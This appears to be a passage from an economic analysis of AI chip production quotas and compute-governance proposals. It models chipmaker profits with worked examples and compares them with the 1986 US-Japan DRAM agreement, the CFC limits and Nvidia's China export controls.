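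Harm may also depend on the total number of chips in existence rather than on one year's output. Newell and Pizer's *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* applied Weitzman's comparison to greenhouse gases, which accumulate in the atmosphere, and found that a price on emissions produces several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit. One year's emissions barely change the total, so the harm from an extra tonne is nearly the same however much is emitted that year.

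This result probably doesn't carry over to AI chips, because one year's production is a large part of the total in use. If chips last five years and production doubles every year, the newest year's chips make up 52 per cent of that total. Their share of computing power is even larger, because newer chips are faster. A single year without a limit could therefore change the risk a great deal.

A constant yearly cap on production doesn't immediately stop the total number of chips in use from growing. Suppose producers have made 20 chips a year for a long time and each lasts five years, so 100 are in use. If a government now caps production at 50 a year and producers make that many, the total rises to 250 over the next five years. A regulator who mainly wanted to give safety research time to catch up would need to limit how fast the total grows, and to tighten that limit as better algorithms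 let developers do more with the same chips.

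## Government limits on output and sales, and what they did to profits

Several past government limits on what producers may make or sell offer some check on the models. Japanese memory makers earned large profits after a 1986 trade agreement led them to cut output. American makers of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, stood to profit from limits that began in 1989, until Congress taxed the chemicals. Nvidia has opposed American limits on exports to China, which have reduced its sales. The memory and CFC limits made the product scarcer for most buyers, which pushes up its price. Under the export limits, Nvidia lost customers in China, while its other customers had at least as many chips available as before.

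### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

In the early 1980s American and Japanese memory makers built too many plants because they expected a boom. A two-year slump followed, and the price of a 256K DRAM, the most important memory chip of the time, fell from nearly $40 to as little as $2, according to Time's *Trade Face-Off*. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) reports that by the end of 1985 Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American firms still making DRAM to sell to other companies. Japanese firms had about three-quarters of the world market in 1986.

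Micron accused the Japanese makers of dumping, which under American law includes selling below the full cost of production. The US government then opened its own dumping case, and its preliminary ruling put duties on newer DRAMs at 20 to 109 per cent. Flamm (1993), in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, shows that the charge proves little about the makers' intentions, because ordinary competition can push the price below average cost for a while when firms learn by doing.

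The two governments settled the cases in July 1986. Every quarter, the US Commerce Department would estimate each Japanese company's costs and set a minimum price for that company's sales in the United States. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) would monitor the prices of Japanese exports to other countries.

Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, points out that the settlement suited the Japanese makers better than duties because they kept the extra income from higher prices. In the running example (P = 120 − Q, with a cost of 20 per chip), three Cournot competitors make 75 chips, sell them at 45 and earn a total profit of 1,875. A duty of 20 per chip would reduce output to 60, raise the price to 60 and cut their total profit to 1,200. If a price floor of 60 led them to make the same number of chips, they would earn 2,400.

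A price floor works only if someone limits output. At a price of 60, each of the three firms would sell 20 chips and earn 800, up from 625. But each could make five more chips at a cost of 20 each and profit by selling them at 59, so all three have a reason to evade the floor.

Evasion was widespread at first. Irwin describes traders who bought cheap chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. The boot of one car held about 25,000 chips, enough to save the buyer more than $40,000.

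MITI responded in February 1987 by advising makers to cut their output by 10 per cent. The American chipmakers' association, which had demanded higher prices, accused MITI of creating artificial shortages. MITI had no legal power to enforce its advice, but a company that ignored it might wait longer for an export licence.

Many companies ignored MITI's directives until April 1987, when President Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. He did so partly because Japanese chips were still selling cheaply in other countries. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, because the tariffs gave companies a reason to comply.

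Japanese makers had already tried and failed to restrict output by themselves. In September 1981, NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu each announced a freeze on production of 64K DRAMs. Oki and Mitsubishi announced increases later that year, and the freeze collapsed. MITI stepped in in February 1982, and American prices stayed at almost double the Japanese level for months. The US Justice Department then investigated the makers for running a cartel, soon after the Commerce Department had complained that their prices were too low. Flamm found that before 1986, restraint seems to have lasted only when officials intervened. This fits the models of rival sellers, in which each firm gains from an industry-wide limit but gains more by breaking it.

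### Who gained and who paid

The first minimum prices relied on old cost data and almost doubled the American price of a 256K DRAM within weeks. The Commerce Department lowered the minimums the next quarter. The larger rise came later, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, according to Irwin, in a market where prices usually fall every year. Buyers without long-term contracts fared much worse, because spot prices roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988.

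Japanese makers earned about $1.2 billion on the newer 1-megabit DRAM in 1988, according to market analysts whom Irwin cites. That is their whole profit on the chip, not the amount the agreement added. For the gain from the agreement itself, Irwin reports a rough calculation by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott:

| Group | Estimated gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Foreign chip producers | +$835 million |
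| American chip producers | +$260 million |
| Buyers | −$1,200 million |

Few American chipmakers were left to benefit. DRAM brought in as much as 60 per cent of Texas Instruments' profit in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years, but no American company returned to the DRAM market.

Computer makers and their customers paid for these gains. Flamm estimated that higher chip prices added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin 1994) notes that the minimum prices did not apply inside Japan, which gave Japanese computer makers an advantage over foreign rivals. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby group to oppose the minimum prices, and the governments dropped the minimums when renewing the agreement in 1991.

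Buyers normally lose more from such a limit than sellers gain. If the three firms in the example cut their output from 75 chips to 50, their profit rises by 625. Buyers lose 1,562.5, partly because they pay more and partly because they go without chips they valued above cost.

Korean companies were outside the agreement, and high prices helped them expand. Samsung kept making 256K DRAMs while leading firms such as Toshiba moved to the next generation, and it earned 320 billion won in one year, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Goldstar and Hyundai also entered the market sooner than they otherwise would have. The agreement gave the Japanese makers a few very profitable years, but it also helped finance the Korean companies that competed with them in the 1990s.

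### How much did the agreement cause?

Irwin and Flamm both think the agreement restricted supply, but they differ on how much it mattered. Irwin attributes the price rise mainly to a surge in demand from computer makers, and adds that MITI's cuts had by then also reduced investment in new capacity. In *Mismanaged Trade* (1996), Flamm puts more weight on coordination. According to *Flawed Policy*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the book's main argument is that the agreement unintentionally encouraged a Japanese cartel, which MITI guided at first and the companies later ran themselves.

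In the earlier paper, Flamm gave three possible causes of the 1988 shortage, which could have operated in any combination. Producers may have underestimated the recovery in demand and overestimated how quickly their factories would improve. MITI's guidance may have reduced output and investment. The companies may have decided to use their joint market power, either because the agreement made it easier or because they had planned to all along.

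The minimum prices alone can't explain the shortage. From late 1987 to late 1989, American contract prices for 256K DRAMs were well above Flamm's estimates of the minimum. The agreement also set minimum prices for EPROMs, another type of memory chip, but EPROM prices did not soar. Irwin argues that this was because American companies had stayed in the EPROM market, so Japanese firms had much less power over the price.

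By late 1987 the industry was approaching full capacity, so MITI's advice to cut production no longer made much difference. Its advice on investment could still matter, because investment determined how many factories there were. MITI reportedly kept giving that advice into 1988. Baldwin (1990), in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, argued that the price floor itself forced companies to reduce capacity.

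Suppose MITI's advice left the three firms in the example with capacity for 60 chips instead of 75, and the number of buyers then doubled. The price would rise from 45 to 90. It would have risen to 82.5 without the advice, so demand would account for most of the increase. The firms would earn 4,200 in total, compared with about 4,688 if they had built the extra capacity. The large profits of 1988 don't prove that restraint raised profits, since the makers might have earned more with more factories. Restraint would have raised their profits only if buyers were less willing to go without memory than the example assumes. The jump in spot prices suggests that they may have been, at least for a few months.

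The difference in price between Japan and other countries is better evidence that the agreement mattered. Large buyers in Japan paid much lower contract prices than foreign buyers throughout 1988 and into 1989, whereas a worldwide surge in demand should have raised prices everywhere. Japanese producers had reported by late 1987 that there were guidelines for dividing exports between regions, and the government had made it harder for independent traders to export chips.

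The strongest signs of private collusion come from 1989, when demand weakened. Prices stayed above the official minimum while companies ran their factories below capacity, and Japanese newspapers wrote about "coordination structures" among the makers. By then MITI had given up its most visible controls, though it still collected detailed production figures and encouraged restraint. Flamm calls the direct evidence anecdotal, because nobody outside the companies had good data on their costs.

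Irwin's emphasis on demand seems right for the price rise of early 1988, while Flamm's account fits 1989 better. MITI had supervised output cuts in 1987, and the chipmakers may have learned from those cuts how to limit output without much help from the ministry.

### Free production rights for CFCs

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to hold production at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20 per cent and eventually by 50 per cent. American output of the two main CFCs had grown by 11 and 14 per cent between 1986 and 1987, according to testimony to Congress from its audit office (Hembra, 1989, *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*), so even the freeze required a cut.

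The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided the American limit among existing producers and importers in proportion to their 1986 sales. The rights were free and tradable, and five domestic producers received more than 96 per cent of them. The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 2,958, close to the DRAM market's in 2026.

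Under the earlier rule for sellers of different sizes, a company gains as long as the remaining fraction of output is larger than its market share. The table applies this rule to the three largest companies, assuming Cournot competition, constant costs, and linear demand that stayed at its 1986 level.

| Company | Share of CFC rights | Effect on profit of a 20% cut | Effect on profit of a 50% cut |
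|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 45.9% | +15% | +4% |
| Allied-Signal | 24.4% | +46% | +53% |
| Pennwalt | 12.6% | +107% | +149% |

DuPont, with nearly half of the market, would gain the least and would lose from any cut deeper than about 54 per cent. All three would lose their entire CFC profit under a complete phase-out, which about 80 countries endorsed in a non-binding declaration in May 1989.

The EPA also expected producers to gain. When it chose free rights in August 1988, it acknowledged that they could bring "substantial windfalls to a small number of CFC and halon producers" (halons are related chemicals for fighting fires). It chose them anyway because they were simple to run and clearly lawful, whereas a court might strike down a fee or an auction. It also worried that a company profiting from high CFC prices would be slower to introduce substitutes.

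Federal Trade Commission staff thought a windfall was likely, but said it could shrink or disappear if average costs rose as factories made less, if companies couldn't find another use for their equipment, or if buyers switched to something else as soon as the price went up. The staff had no information on whether any of these applied to CFCs.

The staff recommended an auction, which would transfer the value of the rights to the government. They also warned that a large company might hoard rights to keep output below the legal limit. In the running example, a firm that held rights to 60 chips and had no competitors would use only 50. Three firms with rights to 20 chips each would use them all, since each would want to make 30 if its rivals made 20 each. Hoarding is mainly a danger when one company buys up its rivals' rights. The staff suggested that the EPA keep the power to reassign unused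 rights.

### The CFC tax

Congress chose a tax instead of an auction. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989 taxed the main CFCs at $1.37 a pound from January 1990, rising to $2.65 in 1993, with lower rates for chemicals that did less damage to ozone.

A tax can make a profitable limit unprofitable without changing output. If the three firms in the example have free rights to 60 chips, they earn 2,400, up from 1,875 before the limit.

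| Tax per chip, with a limit of 60 | Chips made | Producers' total profit | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 8.75 | 60 | 1,875 | 525 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 45 | 675 | 1,800 |

A tax of 8.75 removes the firms' gain from the limit, and a tax of 20 leaves them much worse off than they were before the limit. Above 20, they no longer want to use all their rights, so the tax starts to cut output below the limit. The Commission's staff also warned that a fee set too high would do this. To find the right level, a government would have to know producers' marginal costs, which producers have a strong incentive to misreport.

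The official papers from 1988 and 1989 contain forecasts of windfalls, not measurements. CFC producers also had only six months to earn untaxed profits from the freeze before the tax began. The case is therefore better evidence of what a government can do about a windfall than of how large one would be.

### Why DuPont could accept a phase-out

DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making the regulated CFCs by about the end of the century. A company that cared only about its CFC profits would have preferred a moderate limit, but DuPont was also developing replacements. According to Hembra, it spent more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988 and planned to produce three of them commercially in Michigan and Texas.

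A producer can gain even from a total ban if it owns the substitute. Suppose each of the three firms earns 625 on the original chip, and one of them has a patent on a replacement that costs 40 to make. If the government bans the original, the patent holder has no competitors. It sells 40 replacements at 80 each and earns 1,600, while the other two firms earn nothing. Before the ban, it could hardly have sold any replacements, because the original sold for only 45.

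DuPont's profits from a phase-out were uncertain. The British company ICI and Allied-Signal were developing some of the same replacements, and safety tests could take years. Public pressure and the risk of lawsuits may also have influenced DuPont's decision, so its support for a phase-out doesn't show that it expected to profit from one. Still, a producer accepts a ban much more easily if it has a substitute to sell.

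Under a quota on total computing power, AI chipmakers would have no comparable substitution to make. If the quota counted chips instead, they would have a reason to sell fewer, more powerful ones.

### American limits on AI chip sales to China

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, reducing its performance to comply with earlier US export controls. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and parts it no longer expected to use. It said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of orders, and estimated that it would lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. The charge was large because the chip had few other buyers, since customers outside China could already get faster ones.

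The government later allowed some sales in return for a share of the revenue. It asked for 15 per cent on the H20 in August 2025 and 25 per cent on the more powerful H200 that December. A rule in January 2026 limited exports of each chip to half the volume the seller had shipped to US customers. IFP estimated that this would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s, while Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million.

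In March 2026, officials were also discussing a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Purchases of AMD's similar MI325 would have counted towards the same limit. At the reported price of $27,000, 75,000 chips would cost about $2 billion. Orders for two million chips would have to be spread across at least 27 companies.

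Nvidia has opposed the controls. Huang called them a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had encouraged Chinese competitors. The Chinese government also held back sales, so not all of Nvidia's losses in China come from American rules. In early March 2026 Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s for China while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Later that month Huang said production would restart.

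### Losing a market compared with a cap on output

A cap on total output raises the price for every buyer, but closing one market leaves the price elsewhere unchanged if producers have enough capacity and a constant cost per chip. Suppose half of the buyers in the running example are in China, with the same range of budgets as buyers elsewhere. The table compares a ban on sales to China with a cap that halves total output.

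| | No limit | Sales to China banned | Total output capped at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single seller** | | | |
| Chips sold | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Price | 70 | 70 | 95 |
| Profit | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,875 |
| **Three rivals** | | | |
| Chips sold | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Price | 45 | 45 | 82.5 |
| Total profit | 1,875 | 938 | 2,344 |

The ban and the cap leave the same number of chips on the market. The ban halves profits in both industries, while the cap cuts the single seller's profit by a quarter and raises the three rivals' profit by a quarter. Nvidia's dislike of export controls is therefore weak evidence of how chipmakers in general would respond to a quota on all output.

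In 1986, American chipmakers refused Japan's initial offer to limit only its exports to the United States, because the Japanese makers would have sold the chips cheaply in other countries instead. The Americans wanted higher prices worldwide, which required lower output.

The single seller would lose less profit if the government took a share of its revenue in China than if the government banned sales there. If the share were 25 per cent, the seller would raise its Chinese price from 70 to about 73, and its profit in China would fall from 1,250 to 817. A ban would reduce that profit to zero.

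### When other buyers are waiting

A producer loses less profit from a closed market when it is short of chips. Suppose the single seller can get parts for only 20 chips. If it can sell everywhere, it charges 100 per chip and makes a profit of 1,600. If it can't sell to China, it sells all 20 to the other buyers at 80 each and makes 1,200. It loses a quarter of its profit, instead of the half it would lose without the shortage, and the other buyers get twice as many chips at a lower price.

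The loss can disappear if the seller charges less than buyers would pay, as Nvidia appears to do. At a price of 80, buyers in both markets together want 40 chips, but the seller has only 20. After a ban, buyers outside China still want 20, so the seller earns 1,200 either way.

IFP argues that making new H200s for China leaves fewer chips for American customers. The H200 uses the same type of memory stack as Nvidia's newer B200, so if the supply of that memory is fixed, making 100,000 H200s delays about 75,000 B200s. When Nvidia stopped making H200s in March, it reportedly moved the capacity to Vera Rubin, for which it had many American orders.

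These figures give a rough idea of what Nvidia loses. At $27,000 each, 100,000 H200s bring in $2.7 billion, and Nvidia keeps about $2 billion after paying 25 per cent to the government. It would earn the same revenue from 75,000 B200s at $27,000 each. If B200s sell for more than that, Nvidia earns more revenue by using the memory to make B200s for other customers, though a full comparison would also need to include the cost of making each chip.

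The argument is much weaker for chips that already exist. IFP found only weak public evidence that American customers wanted Nvidia's stock of about 700,000 H200s at current prices. Selling them all to China at $27,000 each would bring in $18.9 billion, or about $14.2 billion after the government's share. A ban on those sales could cost Nvidia most of that money, as the H20 restriction did on a smaller scale. A sudden limit therefore costs a company more than one it can plan for, because the company can move factory capacity to other products but can't easily find new buyers for finished chips.

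Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue in the year to October 2026, even though its forecasts excluded data-centre sales to China. Some H200s may have reached China, but they can't explain most of the growth. Nvidia had 950,000 H200s in stock or made for China by March. Selling all of them in the quarter to October would have brought in $25.7 billion, less than half of the $58.8 billion increase.

The growth shows that Nvidia could prosper without direct sales to China, but the controls may still have reduced its profits. If Chinese buyers had also been competing for its chips, it might have charged higher prices. The controls may also reduce its profits in later years, which its 2026 accounts would not show. A Chinese rival that gains experience and customers while the controls limit Nvidia's sales in China could eventually compete with it in other countries, as Samsung did with the Japanese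 memory makers.

Nvidia kept some Chinese demand after it lost direct sales, because Chinese companies could rent its chips in data centres abroad. If half of the Chinese buyers in the example rented this way, the single seller with enough parts would sell 37.5 chips and earn 1,875, compared with 1,250 if none could.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this route by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule as aimed at remote access. Nvidia's record quarter ended before the rule took effect, so its results include any demand from Chinese companies renting chips abroad. If supply is still short, other customers will probably take the chips those companies would have rented, too. If the shortage has ended, Nvidia will have lost more customers without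 a price rise to make up for them.

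## Proposed compute quotas and what each design does to profits

American export rules restrict who may buy AI chips, but not how many the industry may make in total. Proposals for a total limit differ in who would collect the extra money that buyers pay when chips are scarce, which can matter to a chipmaker as much as the size of the limit. In the running example (P = 120 − Q, with a cost of 20 per chip), a rule that leaves 40 chips in use could cut a single seller's profit by more than a third or raise it by a fifth.

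### What each proposal would limit

The simplest design is the yearly production cap described by Sastry and colleagues, which doesn't specify which companies would get the right to produce. They call it crude and suggest a government "compute reserve" as a possible alternative. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chipmakers' most advanced AI chips at fair market value, then resell them or rent out computing time on them at a pace the governments considered safe.

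In their example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. If AI seemed to be advancing somewhat too fast, it might release half of the chips buyers had ordered and hold the rest for at least six more months. Meanwhile, it could use the stored chips for graphics or low-risk AI projects. At Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026, holding back half of the chips would cost about $108 billion every six months.

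*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production quotas. Chip-producing countries such as the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would coordinate their quotas and divide them among their own manufacturers. A company would need a licence to make more than a set number of high-performance chips. If it exceeded its quota, it could lose the licence, pay a fine, or lose access to lithography machines and design software. Inspectors would compare each factory's output with a digital record of every batch of wafers.

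The proposal draws on three earlier schemes. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, based on expected legitimate use. OPEC coordinates oil production, and the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 used payments and penalties to get farmers to grow less. The governments behind OPEC and the 1933 act wanted to raise producers' incomes, so a chip quota modelled on either scheme might also raise chipmakers' incomes.

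*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on monitoring. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above a set amount of computation and kept nearly all AI chips in monitored data centres. Companies could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track them from the factory to the data centre, and any plant where this wasn't possible would have to stop making them.

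The coalition's governing council could also limit total yearly production, while leaving enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. If monitoring production and preventing smuggling weren't feasible, Scher and colleagues suggest banning all new AI chips instead. A ban would end most of Nvidia's business, since data-centre sales made up 93 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

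The production limit exists because spare factories would let a country that left the agreement build dangerous AI quickly. Gan (2026) makes a related argument in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models a pause in AI development between rival powers. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that secretly resumes development can reach the old frontier sooner, which leaves its rivals less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, the countries have enough reason to cooperate only until month 18.9.

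Some "compute caps" restrict how developers use chips rather than how many chips are produced. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) uses the term for a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The ban would apply to developers however many chips they own.

### Proposals from 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only two, by Al Ramiah et al. and Scher et al., would cap it.

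Most proposals from 2026 also don't limit chip output. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a plan that tracks new chips to make sure they go only to monitored data centres. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies might have to spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power used to make AI more capable at 15 per cent.

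The main exception is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends, rather than predicts, a future in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Governments in this scenario limit how fast new computing power and robots come into use, according to the blog post *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. They auction permits for the limited capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens.

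Rules about how companies use chips can still affect chipmakers by changing demand. Suppose a ban on large training runs lowers the most each buyer will pay by 40, so that P = 80 − Q. A single seller would then make 30 chips and earn 900, down from 2,500, so a production cap of 40 would not affect it. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the ban on large training runs could therefore reduce Nvidia's profits more than the production limit would.

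The fall in demand could be much smaller if companies moved their chips to other work. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, an AI company cuts the share of its computing power used to develop more capable AI from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 per cent. It would need nearly as many chips as before if it could find enough customers. But if every AI company did this, the price of AI services would probably fall, and so would the amount companies would pay for more chips.

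### Who collects the extra money

Suppose several governments each want 40 chips in use but choose different rules. The price is 80 under every rule, so buyers lose the same amount. They lose 450 if a single seller previously sold 50 chips at 70, and 2,012.5 if three Cournot rivals sold 75 at 45. The rules differ in how they divide the money between the producers and the government.

If producers receive the rights for free, they earn 60 on each of 40 chips, or 2,400 in total. This is 100 less than the single seller earned before and 525 more than the three rivals earned together. The American limit on CFCs also began with free rights.

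A tax can reduce output by the same amount. A single seller that pays a tax of t per chip makes (100 − t)/2 chips, so a tax of 20 brings output down to 40. The seller keeps 40 on each chip and earns 1,600, while the government collects 800. Three rivals together make 3(100 − t)/4 chips. Because they start from a higher output, it takes a tax of 46.7 to bring output down to 40. They keep 13.3 on each chip and earn 533 in total, while the government collects 1,867.

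Now suppose the government leaves output unchanged and buys every chip beyond the first 40 for a reserve, at the market price of 80. The single seller still makes 50 chips, sells 40 to ordinary buyers and 10 to the government, and earns 60 on each, or 3,000 in total. The three rivals still make 75, sell 35 of them to the government and together earn 4,500. Taxpayers pay 800 with the single seller and 2,800 with the three rivals, on top of what buyers lose.

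| Rule | Single seller's profit | Government's income | Three rivals' total profit | Government's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2,500 | 0 | 1,875 | 0 |
| Free production rights | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Tax | 1,600 | 800 | 533 | 1,867 |
| Reserve that pays 80 | 3,000 | −800 | 4,500 | −2,800 |
| Reserve that pays the old price | 2,500 | −300 | 1,875 | −175 |

The result in the last row depends heavily on what "fair market value" means. Suppose the reserve buys all 50 chips from the single seller at 70 each, the price before the reserve existed, and resells 40 of them at 80 each. It pays 3,500 and gets 3,200 back, so the seller earns the same as before and holding back 10 chips costs taxpayers 300. Sastry and colleagues expect a reserve to raise chip prices by adding to demand, but they note that such a large buyer might be able to negotiate lower prices, if the law allowed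 it.

A government that only wanted to avoid opposition from a single seller could do so more cheaply by giving it free rights to 40 chips and paying it 100 for its lost profit, much as the 1933 act paid farmers to grow less. Three rival sellers would need no payment, since they would gain from the free rights alone.

### Why a reserve may cost more than it seems

Producers might increase their output. If the government promised to pay 80 for every chip withheld from ordinary buyers, each extra chip would bring a profit of 60 and no longer lower the price of the others. Producers would run every factory at full capacity and then build more. Sastry and colleagues consider this incentive to build factories an advantage of the reserve, because supply would be easier to increase later. But the government would have to pay for the extra chips in the meantime.

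The government could instead announce in advance how many chips it will buy, but sellers would respond to that too. Three Cournot rivals would make three-quarters of a chip more for each chip the reserve buys, so the number in use would fall by only a quarter of a chip. To cut that number from 75 to 40, the reserve would have to buy 140 of the 180 chips produced, at a cost of 11,200. When factories are full, producers can't raise output this way for two or three years, so the figures in the table are a better guide.

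Stored chips also return to the market eventually, unless they become obsolete first. Suppose the reserve releases its 10 chips a year later, when they still perform as well as new ones. The single seller then earns the most by making 45 chips. The price is 65 and the seller's profit is 2,025, which is 475 less than usual, after a gain of 500 the year before. The government gets 650 back. If faster chips had made the stored ones worthless by then, the seller would keep its whole gain and the government would get nothing back.

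### An auction with one bidder

An auction of production rights lets the government collect the value of scarcity, but only if bidders compete. In the example, the right to make one of the 40 chips is worth up to 60 to a producer. If three rivals bid competitively, they would push the price of each right close to 60, giving the government almost 2,400 and leaving themselves almost nothing. With so few bidders, however, there is a danger that each would bid for only a third of the rights to keep the price down.

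A single seller has no competing bidders, so it can buy all 40 rights for next to nothing and earn almost 2,400, about the same as if the government had given the rights away.

The government could set a minimum price, but a minimum of 20 per right is the same as a tax of 20 and leaves the seller with 1,600. With a higher minimum, the seller would buy fewer than 40 rights. The government could also sell all 40 as one package for, say, 2,000. It would need a good estimate of demand and costs to know that the seller would accept, and it would have to be willing to see no chips made if the seller refused.

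Selling permits to chip buyers, so that cloud companies bid against one another, doesn't solve the problem if they all have to buy chips from the same seller. Suppose the 40 buyers who value chips most hold the permits. The seller can charge 80 and still sell all 40 chips. A permit would then be worth nothing to the buyer who values a chip at only 80, and bidders expecting this would offer very little. If chipmakers competed on price until a chip cost 20, a permit would be worth 60 to that buyer. The payments to citizens in *AI 2040* could therefore depend on how hard chipmakers compete.

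### Freezing output while demand grows

A quota may last for years while demand for chips keeps rising. In the running example, buyers will pay 100 − Q more than a chip costs to make. If this rises to 200 − Q but the law freezes a single seller's output at the original 50 chips, the seller earns 150 on each chip, or 7,500 in total. That is three times its former profit, but a quarter less than the 10,000 it could have earned by making 100 chips.

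The company would lobby against the freeze, or at least for a looser one, because it could gain another 2,500 a year, and its higher profit would give it more money to spend on lobbying. Investors who had expected it to earn 10,000 might sell their shares even as its profit tripled. But a government could more easily defend the freeze against claims that it would ruin the industry, because the company would be earning three times its former profit.

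| Amount buyers will pay above cost | Single seller frozen at 50 chips | Single seller without a freeze | Three rivals frozen at 75 chips | Three rivals without a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − Q | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| 200 − Q | 7,500 | 10,000 | 9,375 | 7,500 |
| 400 − Q | 17,500 | 40,000 | 24,375 | 30,000 |

Three rivals would welcome the freeze at first. If their output stays at 75 chips when demand doubles, they earn a quarter more than they would without the freeze. But if demand doubles again, they earn almost a fifth less than they would without it. A company that supports a quota in its first year may therefore oppose it later, unless the quota grows with demand.

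Chipmakers might also gain between a quota's announcement and its start. Barnett warns that governments which expect a ban on advanced AI might stockpile computing power before it takes effect. Companies could do the same before a production quota. A rush of orders would raise prices if factories were already full, but buyers would then have more chips and need fewer new ones in the quota's first years.

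Nvidia's public statements are consistent with a seller that expects to lose from slower growth. In September 2026, AI labs were asking for a coordinated slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyberattacks also served as a sales pitch (Hsiao, 2026, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*). Huang's advice on AI development was to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). This is only weak evidence about a production quota, because a slowdown in AI development could reduce demand for chips, whereas a quota would limit their supply and raise the price.

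### Counting chips or computing power

If a quota counts chips, producers have a reason to make each chip more powerful. Suppose a producer can make a double chip, which does the work of two ordinary ones, for 50. Without a quota nobody makes it, because two ordinary chips cost only 40. Under a quota of 40 chips, replacing an ordinary chip with a double one is the only way to sell more computing power, and each replacement adds 30 to the producer's costs.

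A single seller would upgrade only 5 of its 40 chips, giving it the computing power of 45 ordinary chips to sell. It would earn 2,425, slightly more than the 2,400 it would earn without upgrading. Three rivals would upgrade 27.5 of their 40 chips, because each ignores how its extra computing power lowers the others' prices. Together they would sell the equivalent of 67.5 ordinary chips and earn 1,919. Their upgrades would undo most of the reduction the regulator wanted and eliminate nearly all of the 525 they would otherwise have gained.

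The rivals would therefore be better off if the quota counted computing power, and the regulator would probably prefer that too. Double chips would then use up twice as much of the quota, and nobody would make them at 50 each. Sastry and colleagues write about limiting the amount of AI compute, which suggests this kind of quota. Scher and colleagues measure groups of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s with the same capacity, and a production quota could use that unit too.

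A quota on total computing power would shift some of the loss to suppliers. If Nvidia doubled the computing power of each chip, it could fill the same quota with half as many chips. It would then buy fewer wafers from TSMC, unless the more powerful chips were also larger.

A company could also get round a quota that covers only high-performance chips by making large numbers of chips that fall just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with export controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest defining high-performance chips by their computing density, memory bandwidth or results on standard tests.

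According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, *AI 2040* suggests measures for consumer chips if production seems likely to reach about twice current levels. Governments could limit production of ordinary consumer chips through tradable quotas, while allowing unlimited production of chips redesigned so that nobody could use them to train AI. Sellers would then have good reason to switch to the safer design.

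A treaty could also stop chips from improving. Article VIII of a draft treaty published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. Customers could no longer upgrade, which is their main reason to replace Nvidia chips that still work. But the restriction would protect Nvidia from a rival with a better design and save it much of its research spending.

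Even a quota on computing power loses some of its effect as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. To offset this fully, a regulator would have to cut a quota of 40 to about 13 after one year and about 4 after two. With demand unchanged, a single seller's profit would fall from 2,400 to about 1,160 and then to about 420. Buyers might pay more for each chip if algorithms were better, which would reduce the loss. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms instead, so that the limits wouldn't have to tighten so fast.

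### Investment, outside producers and equipment makers

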